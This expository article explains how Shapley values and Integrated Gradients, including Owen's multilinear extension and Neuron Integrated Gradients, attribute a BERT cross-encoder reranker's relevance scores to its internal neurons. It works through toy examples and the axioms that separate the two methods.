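# Approximating Shapley values with Integrated Gradients to score groups of neurons in a ranking model

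## Ranking models, their neurons and the Shapley value

A ranking model, or reranker, gives each pair of a query and a document a relevance score, and a search system sorts the documents by that score. Many current rerankers are neural networks with tens of thousands of internal units, or neurons. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members, is a precise measure of how much of a score is due to one neuron or a group of them. A neuron's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which one could switch the neurons on. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of realistic size. Integrated Gradients is a candidate for approximating it with much less computation, because it needs only the gradients of the output along a path from a reference input to the actual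 one. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the neurons of a ranking model in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*

### How a cross-encoder produces a score

Search systems commonly work in two steps. A fast method such as BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the query, retrieves perhaps a thousand candidates, and a slower model then reorders them. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) built the reordering model that later papers call MonoBERT. They started from BERT, a language model presented by Devlin, Chang and colleagues in *BERT* (2018) that needs only one extra output layer to adapt to a new task. They joined the query, cut to at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the passage into a sequence of up to 512 tokens. A classification token starts the sequence, and separator tokens mark where the query and the passage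 end. They trained the model to output the probability that the passage is relevant. It scores each passage independently, and sorting the passages by probability gives the ranking.

This type of ranking model, which processes the query and passage together, is called a cross-encoder. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) describe cross-encoders as the most effective but least efficient models in the field. The network has to run once for every candidate passage, which helps explain the inefficiency.

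The input passes through a stack of identically structured layers, each of which updates the token vectors first by attention and then by a feed-forward network. BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, 768 numbers for each token and 3,072 units in the middle of each feed-forward network (*MosaicBERT*, 2023).

In the attention step, each head computes for every token a set of positive weights over all the tokens in the input, which add up to 1. The weights depend on how well a vector derived from the receiving token lines up with vectors derived from the sending tokens. The head then passes the receiving token a weighted sum of information from the senders. Attention is the only operation in the network that moves information from one token to another, so any comparison between a word in the query and a word in the passage has to go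 through a head.

The feed-forward step works on each token separately. If x is the token's vector after attention, the step computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{GELU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i\,u_i + c$$

where the vectors w and u and the constants b and c are weights that the network learned in training. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each scalar a is one feed-forward neuron, and its size determines how much of the fixed vector u the layer adds to the token. After each step the network adds the result to the vector that was there before and rescales the sum (layer normalisation). Since the rescaling depends on the whole vector, the effect of one neuron depends to some degree on what all the others have contributed.

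Researchers define neurons differently. In 2024 Vast and colleagues counted the outputs of every linear transformation, which include the vectors inside the attention heads as well as the feed-forward units. In 2026 Vast and colleagues narrowed the definition to the scalar a above and studied attention through the attention weights, because many activations in a transformer have no privileged basis. Rotating the coordinate system in which a head compares its vectors changes none of the attention weights, so an individual coordinate there means little by itself. GELU, however, acts on each feed-forward coordinate separately, which ties the computation to those axes. Both studies pool a neuron's activity over all input tokens, since the same neuron operates at every position.

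After the last layer, a small network turns the vector of the classification token into one number, the logit, and the sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Sorting passages by logit or by probability gives the same order, but the choice affects how credit is divided, because raising the logit from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 2 to 4 lifts the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98.

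### Judging the order with nDCG@10

The usual measure of a ranking's quality is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Human assessors give each passage a relevance grade, and the measure adds up the grades of the top ten with a discount that grows with rank:

$$\mathrm{DCG@10} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\mathrm{rel}_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1. If only one passage is relevant, a ranking gets 1 for putting it first, 0.5 for putting it third, 0.29 for putting it tenth, and 0 for putting it any lower.

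Vast and colleagues had three BERT-based cross-encoders rerank the top 100 passages from BM25 on ten test collections. On the 2019 edition of the TREC Deep Learning track, a standard web-search benchmark, BM25's order had an nDCG@10 of 0.51 and the cross-encoders scored between 0.71 and 0.74. Averaged over all ten collections, the gap was smaller, with BM25 at 0.41 and the cross-encoders at 0.52 or 0.53. On the biomedical collection BioASQ, BM25 was slightly ahead of all three. They also scored a random order of the candidates, which got 0.24 on the 2019 web-search data, and the worst possible order, which still got 0.12 on the medical collection NFCorpus because very few of its passages have a grade of zero. These baselines help in interpreting how far nDCG@10 falls when someone switches off part of a network.

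The metric nDCG@10 depends only on the order of the passages. A neuron that adds the same amount to every candidate's score may account for a large share of each score without affecting the ranking. A neuron's contribution to a score can therefore differ greatly from its contribution to ranking quality.

### Why removing one neuron at a time is not enough

The obvious way to find out what a neuron contributes is to take it away. In an ablation, researchers set the neuron to a reference value, often zero, run the network again and measure the change. A toy scorer with three neurons is enough to see where this goes wrong:

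s = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) + h3

Suppose the query is about what pythons eat. The neuron h1 might be active when the passage contains the word "python" and h2 when the passage is about animals, and only the two together exceed the threshold of 2. h3 adds to the score directly. For one passage, the activations are h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and h3 = 1, so the score is ReLU(1) + 1 = 2.

Setting h1 to zero lowers the score from 2 to 1, and so does setting h2 to zero. Setting both to zero also leaves a score of 1, so the pair together contributes only 1. Removing h3 lowers the score by 1 as well. The three individual drops therefore add up to 3, which is more than the full score of 2. If we instead start from zero and switch on a single neuron, h1 and h2 each yield 0 and h3 yields 1. These add up to only 1, which leaves half of the score unattributed.

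Removing neurons one at a time can also miss some neurons altogether. If the score were instead max(h1, h2), with both activations at 1, removing either neuron alone would leave the score unchanged, while removing both would lower it to 0. Vast and colleagues tentatively suggest that MonoBERT has more parameters than it needs and has learned several parallel ways of doing the same thing. If they are right, single removals would understate the importance of many of MonoBERT's neurons.

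In all these cases, a neuron's contribution depends on which other neurons are active. A removal test measures that contribution only with all the other neurons switched on.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value handles this by considering every setting. It starts from a value function v, which gives the model's output when only a chosen set of neurons is active. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, define v for input features, where those in the set S keep their actual values and the rest take baseline values. The same definition applies to neurons. For the toy scorer with a baseline of zero, v is 0 for the empty set, for h1 alone and for h2 alone. It is 1 for h3 alone and for each of the three pairs, and 2 for all three neurons.

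In game theory the neurons would be players and a set of them a coalition. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, define the Shapley value of player i among n players as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

where the sum runs over all n! orders π of the players and P is the set of players that come before i in that order. In words, one lines the neurons up, switches them on one after another and notes how much the output rises when neuron i joins. One then repeats this for every possible line-up and takes the average. Three neurons have six orders:

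| Order of switching on | h1 adds | h2 adds | h3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1, h3, h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2, h1, h3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2, h3, h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h3, h1, h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3, h2, h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Whichever of h1 and h2 is added later meets the threshold and raises the score by 1. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Adding h3 always raises the score by 1, so its value is 1. The three values sum to 2, the whole score.

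Many orders place the same neurons before i, and one can group them together. This gives an equivalent formula over sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the full set of neurons. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. The neurons before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Adding h1 changes the value only for the sets {h2}, with weight 1/6, and {h2, h3}, with weight 1/3, so the total is again 1/2.

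The case for this average rests on four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the difference between what the full set and the empty set achieve, a requirement the removal test failed. Symmetry requires equal values for two neurons that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them. The null player axiom requires a value of zero for a neuron that never changes the output, whatever else is active. Linearity requires that when one value function is the sum of two others, a neuron's value under it is the sum of its values under those two. One can check linearity on the toy scorer by splitting it into ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) and h3, dividing each part among the neurons separately and adding the results. Rozemberczki and colleagues state the theorem, which goes back to Shapley, that the Shapley value is the only single-valued rule that satisfies all four axioms.

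The linearity of the Shapley value is especially convenient for ranking. The order of two passages depends on the difference between their scores, and a neuron's Shapley value for that difference is its value for one passage minus its value for the other. Likewise, its value for the average score over a thousand query-passage pairs is the average of its values for the individual pairs.

Symmetry is perhaps easier to dispute. The activation of h1 is twice that of h2, so one could feel that h1 deserves more of the credit. But the Shapley value depends only on what happens when each neuron is fully on or fully off, and the two are then interchangeable because neither achieves anything without the other. The axioms above do not determine whether to choose a method that takes the size of the activations into account.

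Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which each group of neurons enters or leaves as one player. If h1 and h2 form a group, there are two players and two orders in which they can enter, and the group and h3 each get a value of 1. In this example the group's value equals the sum of its members' values, but this does not hold in general.

### What "absent" means

The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide the total value once a value function is given, but not which value function to use. For a neural network, that choice is far from obvious because a neuron always has some activation, so one has to decide what to replace it with when the neuron is left out of a coalition.

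The simplest option is to set the neuron's output to zero. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) computed Shapley values for the filters of image-recognition networks and preferred to replace a filter's output with its mean over a set of validation images. They argued that the mean blocks the information passing through the filter but keeps the average signal that later layers receive, whereas zeros disturb that signal too. Another option is to use the neuron's activation on an uninformative baseline input, such as a text made up only of padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs up to length. Finally, one can return the neuron's weights to their values before fine-tuning. This measures how much of the score is due to what the neuron learned from the ranking data rather than from pre-training.

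These options can give quite different answers. Suppose the toy neurons' mean activations over many passages are 1, 1 and 0, and we use these as the reference instead of zeros. The score with every neuron at its mean is ReLU(0) + 0 = 0, so there are still 2 points to divide. But h2 is already at its mean, so its Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 0. Raising h1 from 1 to 2 now clears the threshold by itself, so its Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 1. Both splits are valid, because the passage would score lower if h2 were zero, but h2 is no more active here than in an average passage.

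The toy scorer has all its neurons in one layer, but in a deep network, switching off a neuron in layer 3 changes the input to layer 4 and so alters the activations of neurons that are still switched on. Ghorbani and Zou allow this and run the modified network with all its weights unchanged. They object to treating a single layer's neurons as input features because the resulting scores leave out interactions with neurons in other layers. The value function can also vary. The toy example uses the score for one passage, Ghorbani and Zou use performance measures such as accuracy, and a ranker could equally well use nDCG@10.

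### The cost of an exact answer

Each neuron is either in the active set or out of it, so n neurons have 2^n possible sets, and an exact calculation needs the model's output for all of them. The toy scorer needs eight evaluations. If one run of a ranker takes a millisecond, the calculation for a single query and passage takes about 17 minutes with 20 neurons, 12 days with 30 and 35 years with 40.

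BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons, or 36,864 in total, so the number of possible sets is 2 to the power 36,864, which has 11,098 digits. BERT-large, with 24 layers of 4,096, has 98,304 neurons. Even the 144 attention heads of BERT-base form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. The exact calculation is feasible only for very coarse groups. If all the feed-forward neurons of a layer count as one player, for example, BERT-base has 12 players and 4,096 sets. Anything finer requires approximation. One option is to sample a limited number of orders, as Ghorbani and Zou did. Another is to raise all the activations gradually together instead of switching them on or off, so that gradients can replace the separate runs.

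## How Integrated Gradients relates to the Shapley value

The Shapley value compares outputs with neurons on and off, but one can also compute it from gradients. The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed how in 1972, using a formula very similar to that of Integrated Gradients (IG).

Suppose each neuron i is on with probability q_i, independently of the others. Let f be the average output over all the on/off combinations that can occur:

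$$f(q_1,\dots,q_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big[\prod_{j\in S}q_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-q_j)\Big]\,v(S)$$

Here v is the value function from before, and the expression in square brackets is the probability that exactly the neurons in S are on. The function f is the multilinear extension of v, meaning that no q appears in it with a power above 1. If every probability is 0 or 1, only one combination can occur and f equals v. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes that f is the only multilinear polynomial that matches v on every set of players. In the toy scorer, h1 and h2 together add 1 when both are on, and h3 adds 1 whenever it is on, so f = q1·q2 + q3.

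*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives Owen's theorem as

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_i}(q,\dots,q)\,dq$$

In words, one gives all neurons the same probability q, raises q from 0 to 1 and averages the slope of f in the direction of neuron i. That slope is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_i}(q,\dots,q)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

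which is the amount neuron i adds, on average, when each of the others is on with probability q. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) builds on this probabilistic reading.

The integral gives the Shapley value because averaging over q is equivalent to averaging over the orders in which neurons switch on. If every neuron switches on independently at a uniformly random moment between 0 and 1, all orders are equally likely, and when one switches on at moment q, each of the others is already on with probability q. The probability that a particular set of s other neurons is on and the rest are off is therefore q^s(1 − q)^(n−1−s). Its integral from 0 to 1 is s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!, the Shapley weight of a set with s members. In the toy scorer, the slope for h1 is q2. Setting q2 = q and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, the same value as averaging over the six orders.

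### Integrated Gradients and the Aumann-Shapley value

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG for the input features of a network, such as the pixels of an image. Written for neurons, their formula is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(h_i-h_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_i}\big(h'+t(h-h')\big)\,dt$$

where F is the output as a function of the activations h, and h′ is the baseline. One starts at the baseline, moves all the activations towards their actual values at a common pace, and records the gradient for each neuron along the way. A neuron's score is its average gradient times the total change in its activation. The formula applies directly to the neurons of a single layer, as in the toy scorer. In a deep network, hidden activations usually follow curved paths as the input changes, and the formula then needs an adjustment.

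A fraction t of the way along the path, the toy activations are 2t, t and t, and the score is ReLU(3t − 2) + t. The ReLU is zero until t reaches 2/3, so the gradient for h1 and h2 is 0 over the first two thirds of the path and 1 over the last third. The gradient for h3 is always 1. IG therefore gives h1 a score of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, h2 a score of 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 and h3 a score of 1.

These add up to 2, the whole score. IG always has this property, called completeness, as long as the output is reasonably smooth. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all neurons of gradient times change in activation, and integrating that sum gives F(h) − F(h′). Using only the gradient at the end of the path doesn't guarantee completeness. For the toy scorer, multiplying the final gradients by the activations gives 2, 1 and 1, which add up to twice the score. This method can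 also give a score of zero to a neuron that affects the output. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − h). As h rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat at h = 2, so the final gradient is zero.

The IG formula predates work on explaining neural networks. In a 1974 book, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley defined a value for games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Economists later used this value to divide the cost of a project among participants with different demands. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the Aumann-Shapley charge, written for a differentiable function and a reference point, is exactly the IG formula.

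A theory of infinitely many players can apply to three neurons if each neuron is cut into pieces. Suppose the activation of h1, which is 2, consists of two pieces of size 1 that can be switched on separately, and h2 is a single piece of size 1. The sum h1 + h2 then exceeds the threshold of 2 only when all three pieces are on. The pieces are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. This gives h1 a total of 2/3 and h2 1/3, which are their IG scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the general case, in which each feature is cut into m equal steps and the Shapley value is applied to all the steps. A random order of the steps corresponds to a staircase path from the baseline to the actual values, and as m grows, these paths cluster around the straight line between them. For a smooth function, the result approaches IG.

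Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) observed this convergence in *OperatorSHAP*, using models of physical systems where the players are points in space. For a fluid equation, they compared Shapley values estimated on grids of 32 and 128 points with a learned Aumann-Shapley density, and the values were closer to the density on the finer grid. Refining the grid is natural in physics, but a neuron in a ranking model is a definite unit with a fixed activation for a given input. Dividing it changes the question from how much the neuron matters to how much each part of its activation matters.

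### When the two methods agree

The formulas are easiest to compare if one measures each neuron's progress from baseline to actual value on a scale from 0 to 1. Let g(q1, …, qn) be the network's output when neuron i has covered a fraction q_i of that distance. Then

$$\text{Shapley: }\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_i}(q,\dots,q)\,dq\qquad\qquad\text{IG: }\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial q_i}(q,\dots,q)\,dq$$

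The functions f and g are equal whenever every q is 0 or 1. In between, f is the average output of networks in which each neuron is fully on or off, while g is the output of one network in which every neuron is partly on. Halfway along the diagonal, the toy scorer has f = 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, while halving all the activations gives g = ReLU(1.5 − 2) + 0.5 = 0.5.

If g is multilinear, it equals f, because only one multilinear polynomial fits the on/off values. IG then gives exact Shapley values. For example, if the output is h1·h2 and both activations are 1, the gradient for h1 is h2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so IG gives h1 a score of 1/2. By symmetry, h2 gets the same score. The Shapley values are also 1/2 each, because each neuron adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. For linear models, the simplest case, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial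 Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) shows that IG and several cruder methods all give exact Shapley values when the baseline is zero.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can agree even when neurons are redundant. Suppose the output is 1 − (1 − h1/2)(1 − h2/2), again with both activations at 1. Each neuron alone gives 0.5, but the two together give only 0.75, and both methods assign 0.375 to each. This example is a small instance of a game that *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) solves by Owen's method.

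The two methods also still agree if we add any function of a single neuron, even a nonlinear one. Both credit the whole change in such a function to the neuron it depends on, and both are linear, so the scores add. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that the two methods agree for every choice of start and end values if and only if the function is a multilinear function plus a sum of one-variable functions. They also showed that, for functions of this kind, only one method satisfies five fairly mild axioms.

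The qualifier "for every choice" is needed because the two methods can agree on some inputs without agreeing on all of them. If h1 and h2 in the toy scorer were both 1.5, symmetry would force both methods to give 1/2 each, although the ReLU is not multilinear. Agreement on one query and passage is therefore weak evidence that the methods will agree on the next.

A transformer is well outside the class of functions for which IG gives exact Shapley values. GELU, the attention weights and layer normalisation all combine several neurons in ways that no multilinear function can reproduce. The two methods are guaranteed to agree at most for units that feed linearly into the logit, and only when the logit is the output being explained. Suppose two such units add 3 and 1 to a logit that starts at 0. Both methods give them 3 and 1 on the logit scale. On the probability scale, where the output rises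 from 0.50 to 0.98, the Shapley values are 0.35 and 0.13, while IG gives 0.36 and 0.12.

### Where they differ, and who would defend which answer

Here are the scores for several small functions, all with a baseline of zero:

| Output | Activations | Shapley value | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1·h2 | (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) + h3 | (2, 1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 1 |
| h1·h2² | (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
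| min(h1, h2) | (1, 3) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| (h1 + h2)³ | (5, 1) | 170, 46 | 180, 36 |
| max(h1, h2) | (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | undefined |

In the toy scorer, someone who prefers IG would point out that h1 and h2 enter the threshold only through their sum, so an extra unit of h1 always has the same effect as an extra unit of h2. IG credits both with 1/3 per unit, whereas the Shapley value gives h1 1/4 per unit and h2 1/2 per unit. Someone who prefers the Shapley value would appeal to symmetry, since removing either neuron has the same effect.

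A similar argument applies to the product h1·h2². Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, calculate its IG scores by integrating the gradients along the path, which are t² for h1 and 2t² for h2, to get 1/3 and 2/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that for any product of powers, IG divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the variables that appear. In their example, one variable is raised to the power of 100 and multiplied by another, and IG gives the first 100/101 of the credit. They regard an equal split as naive here, given the function's structure.

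One argument for the Shapley value is that IG scores depend on the scale on which one measures a neuron, for example before or after its activation function. If one recorded u = h2² instead of h2, the same network would compute h1·u, with u rising from 0 to 1, and IG would give 1/2 each. The Shapley value uses only the two end points, so a change of scale does not affect it.

For min(h1, h2), IG credits everything to the smaller activation, because the larger one never limits the output along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between this and an equal split "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi return to the example with activations of 5 and 1 and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, which appear to be a mistake. By their own definition, the minimum is 0 unless both variables are on, so the values should be 1/2 each.

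The last row shows that IG can fail to give an answer. With equal activations, the path for max(h1, h2) runs along the line h1 = h2, where the function has no gradient, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out. This is easy to fix, since replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation gives each neuron 1/2, and BERT's GELU is already smooth. Ranking metrics are a more serious problem. nDCG@10 changes only when passages swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and IG would give every neuron a score of zero. Stiller and colleagues mention the same problem for thresholded predictions. The Shapley value avoids it because it needs only outputs. To use IG, one has to explain a smooth quantity such as the logit and then measure the neurons' effect on the ranking separately.

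### The axioms that separate them

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies its four axioms when players are either on or off, but Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the continuous versions of those axioms. They compare IG with the version of the Shapley value used here, which they call baseline Shapley. Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, the counterpart of the null player axiom. They also satisfy affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when a variable's units or zero point change, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

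Only baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity. This property requires that if the output never falls when a neuron becomes more active, then raising that neuron's activation, with everything else fixed, never lowers its score. IG can violate this, as min(h1, h2) shows. With h2 at 1 and h1 at 0.9, IG gives h1 the full 0.9. If h1 rises to 1.1, h2 becomes the smaller of the two and h1's IG score drops to 0, although the output has gone up. The Shapley value of h1 rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Chen and colleagues likewise credit baseline Shapley with all six of these properties and IG with all except demand monotonicity. This failure matters when comparing a neuron's scores across passages, because a more active neuron could get a lower score just because it had overtaken another.

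Only IG satisfies proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the activations when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. IG therefore divides the ReLU part of the toy scorer 2 to 1 and gives 180 and 36 for the cube of 5 + 1, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the activations have different weights in the sum, IG divides the credit in proportion to weight times activation, which suits neurons that feed into a common unit in the next layer.

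Opinions on proportionality are mixed. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls it desirable in computer vision. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that at first glance it makes more sense for sharing costs, where all the investors put in the same currency, than for explaining a model. Sundararajan and Najmi think it has a further advantage because it forces a smooth path from baseline to input. For an image, IG passes through darker versions of the picture, whereas baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with original ones, which is likely to create less realistic inputs. Which method has the advantage is less clear inside a ranker, where it is unusual both for half the neurons to be at zero and for every neuron to have exactly 40% of its normal activation.

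### Is IG the only method that satisfies its axioms?

A path method integrates gradients along a path from baseline to input. To justify IG, Sundararajan and colleagues first used a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function. They then claimed that IG, which uses the straight path, is the only path method that treats symmetric variables equally. They acknowledged that averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms, and that the Shapley value is such an average, over the n! paths that change one variable at a time.

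Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem concerns costs that never fall when demand rises, and cost shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall when an activation rises, and scores can be negative. Their counterexample uses h1·h2 with the baseline at (0, 0) and the actual activations at (1, 0). The path raises h2 to 1, then raises h1 to 1, then lowers h2 back to 0. The output rises by 1 while h1 changes and falls by 1 while h2 changes, so the scores are 1 and −1. Scoring along this path satisfies all four axioms, but no average of paths that move steadily from baseline to input could produce these scores. The result is also absurd, because h2 receives −1 even though its activation is the same at the end as at the start.

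To exclude such cases, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the variables move from baseline to actual values. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages over steadily moving paths, at least for smooth functions, and they extend the result to many networks with ReLU units. The same axiom repairs the argument of Sundararajan and Najmi, whose uniqueness claims also draw on the theory of cost sharing. But both IG and the Shapley value belong to this class, so membership in it is no reason to choose one over the other.

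The symmetry part of the original argument also had a gap. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that a path can satisfy symmetry by being straight whenever two symmetric variables have equal values, and still bend in all other cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which forces the path to keep the same shape whatever the values are. With this condition, IG is the only method that follows a single steadily moving path and treats symmetric variables equally. They also prove that IG is the only method, with or without a path, that satisfies completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.

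Another of their results replaces proportionality with a condition on gradients. If the gradient for one variable is never larger than the gradient for another, its score per unit of change must not be larger either. For smooth functions, IG is again the only method that satisfies this condition together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. The condition generalizes the per-unit argument about h1 and h2, and it is probably the best argument for IG as a method in its own right.

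IG has sound uniqueness theorems, but each depends on an axiom that the Shapley value violates or on a restriction to a single path. None of them implies that IG accurately estimates the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

### Why many small contributions bring the scores together

IG is a practical stand-in for the Shapley value because it takes much less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues report that IG needs between 20 and 300 gradient calls, and each call gives the gradients for all the neurons at once. A sampled Shapley value needs many orderings of the neurons, and going through BERT-base's feed-forward neurons one at a time in a single order takes 36,864 runs of the network.

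IG can also come closer to the Shapley value in a larger network. Suppose the output is a smooth function of a total to which many neurons contribute. Halfway along its path, IG passes through exactly half the total. Owen's formula instead switches each neuron on with probability 1/2, which gives half the total on average but with some random spread. In the toy scorer, h1 + h2 is then equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1. If 1,000 neurons contributed 0.003 each to the same total of 3, the standard deviation would be only 0.05. Nearly all the on/off combinations would then have almost the same total as the point on IG's path, and the two methods would give nearly the same scores. Aumann and Shapley designed their value for this situation, with many players who are each negligible.

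A large number of neurons is not enough on its own, however. If 500 neurons contributed 0.1 each and another 500 contributed −0.094 each, the total would again be 3, but the standard deviation would be 1.5, more than in the toy scorer. A few dominant neurons would have a similar effect. Completeness does limit the error in one respect. IG and the Shapley value always distribute the same total, so any credit that IG wrongly gives to one neuron must come from others. How much credit is misplaced in an actual ranker depends on how its neurons combine, and can only be found by measurement.

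## Computing Integrated Gradients for neurons inside a ranking model

In the toy scorer, the path could run straight from zero activations to the actual ones. In a cross-encoder, which has a dozen or more layers, the usual method changes only the input, moving it gradually from an empty text to the actual query and passage. The activations of all the neurons change with the input, and each neuron gets credit for the part of the score change that passes through it.

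### From conductance to Neuron Integrated Gradients

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, named this quantity conductance and described it as the flow of attribution through a hidden unit. Its definition starts from ordinary IG for input features. In a ranker, the features x_i are the coordinates of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. If the y_j are the neurons of one hidden layer, the chain rule splits the gradient for feature i into one term per neuron:

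$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The term for neuron j is the part of the feature's influence that goes through that neuron. To get the neuron's conductance, one keeps only this term in the IG formula and adds up the results for all the features:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

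Computed as written, this requires the derivative of every neuron with respect to every feature, and a BERT-base input of 512 tokens has 393,216 features. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation did not scale well. Lundstrom and colleagues suspect that the standard software causes this, because it is designed to compute the gradient of one output with respect to many inputs, not the derivatives of many outputs.

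Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that these derivatives are unnecessary. On a straight path, x_i − x_i′ is the rate at which feature i changes with t. Multiplying it by ∂y_j/∂x_i and adding up over all the features gives, by the chain rule again, the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes. The formula therefore simplifies to

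$$\mathrm{NIG}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{dt}\,dt$$

This method is called Neuron Integrated Gradients (NIG). It equals conductance but is computed without the sum over features, and one can measure the change in a neuron's activation by subtracting its value in one forward pass from its value in the next.

### The calculation step by step

In practice, a sum over n small steps replaces the integral:

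$$\mathrm{NIG}_j\approx\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\,\Big[y_j\big(x^{(k)}\big)-y_j\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big]$$

Here x^(k) is the point a fraction k/n of the way from the baseline to the actual input. For a cross-encoder, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a baseline input, such as a text of padding tokens, and compute the embeddings of both the baseline and the actual query-passage pair.
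2. Place n evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two sets of embeddings.
3. Run the network forward at each point and record the activation of every neuron.
4. Run it backward from the chosen output to get the gradient for every neuron.
5. Multiply each gradient by the change in that neuron's activation since the previous point, and add up the products.
6. Add up each neuron's results over all the tokens, and average over many query-passage pairs.

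With 100 steps, one pair takes 101 forward passes and 100 backward passes, which cover all the neurons in all the layers.

The last step averages over pairs because scores for a single pair depend heavily on its text, and Vast and colleagues wanted to find neurons that matter to ranking in general. In 2024 they used only pairs for which MonoBERT's prediction matched the human judgement, averaged relevant and non-relevant pairs separately, and kept the neurons with the highest means. Selecting by mean can miss a neuron that strongly raises the score of some passages and strongly lowers the score of others, because its positive and negative scores cancel out.

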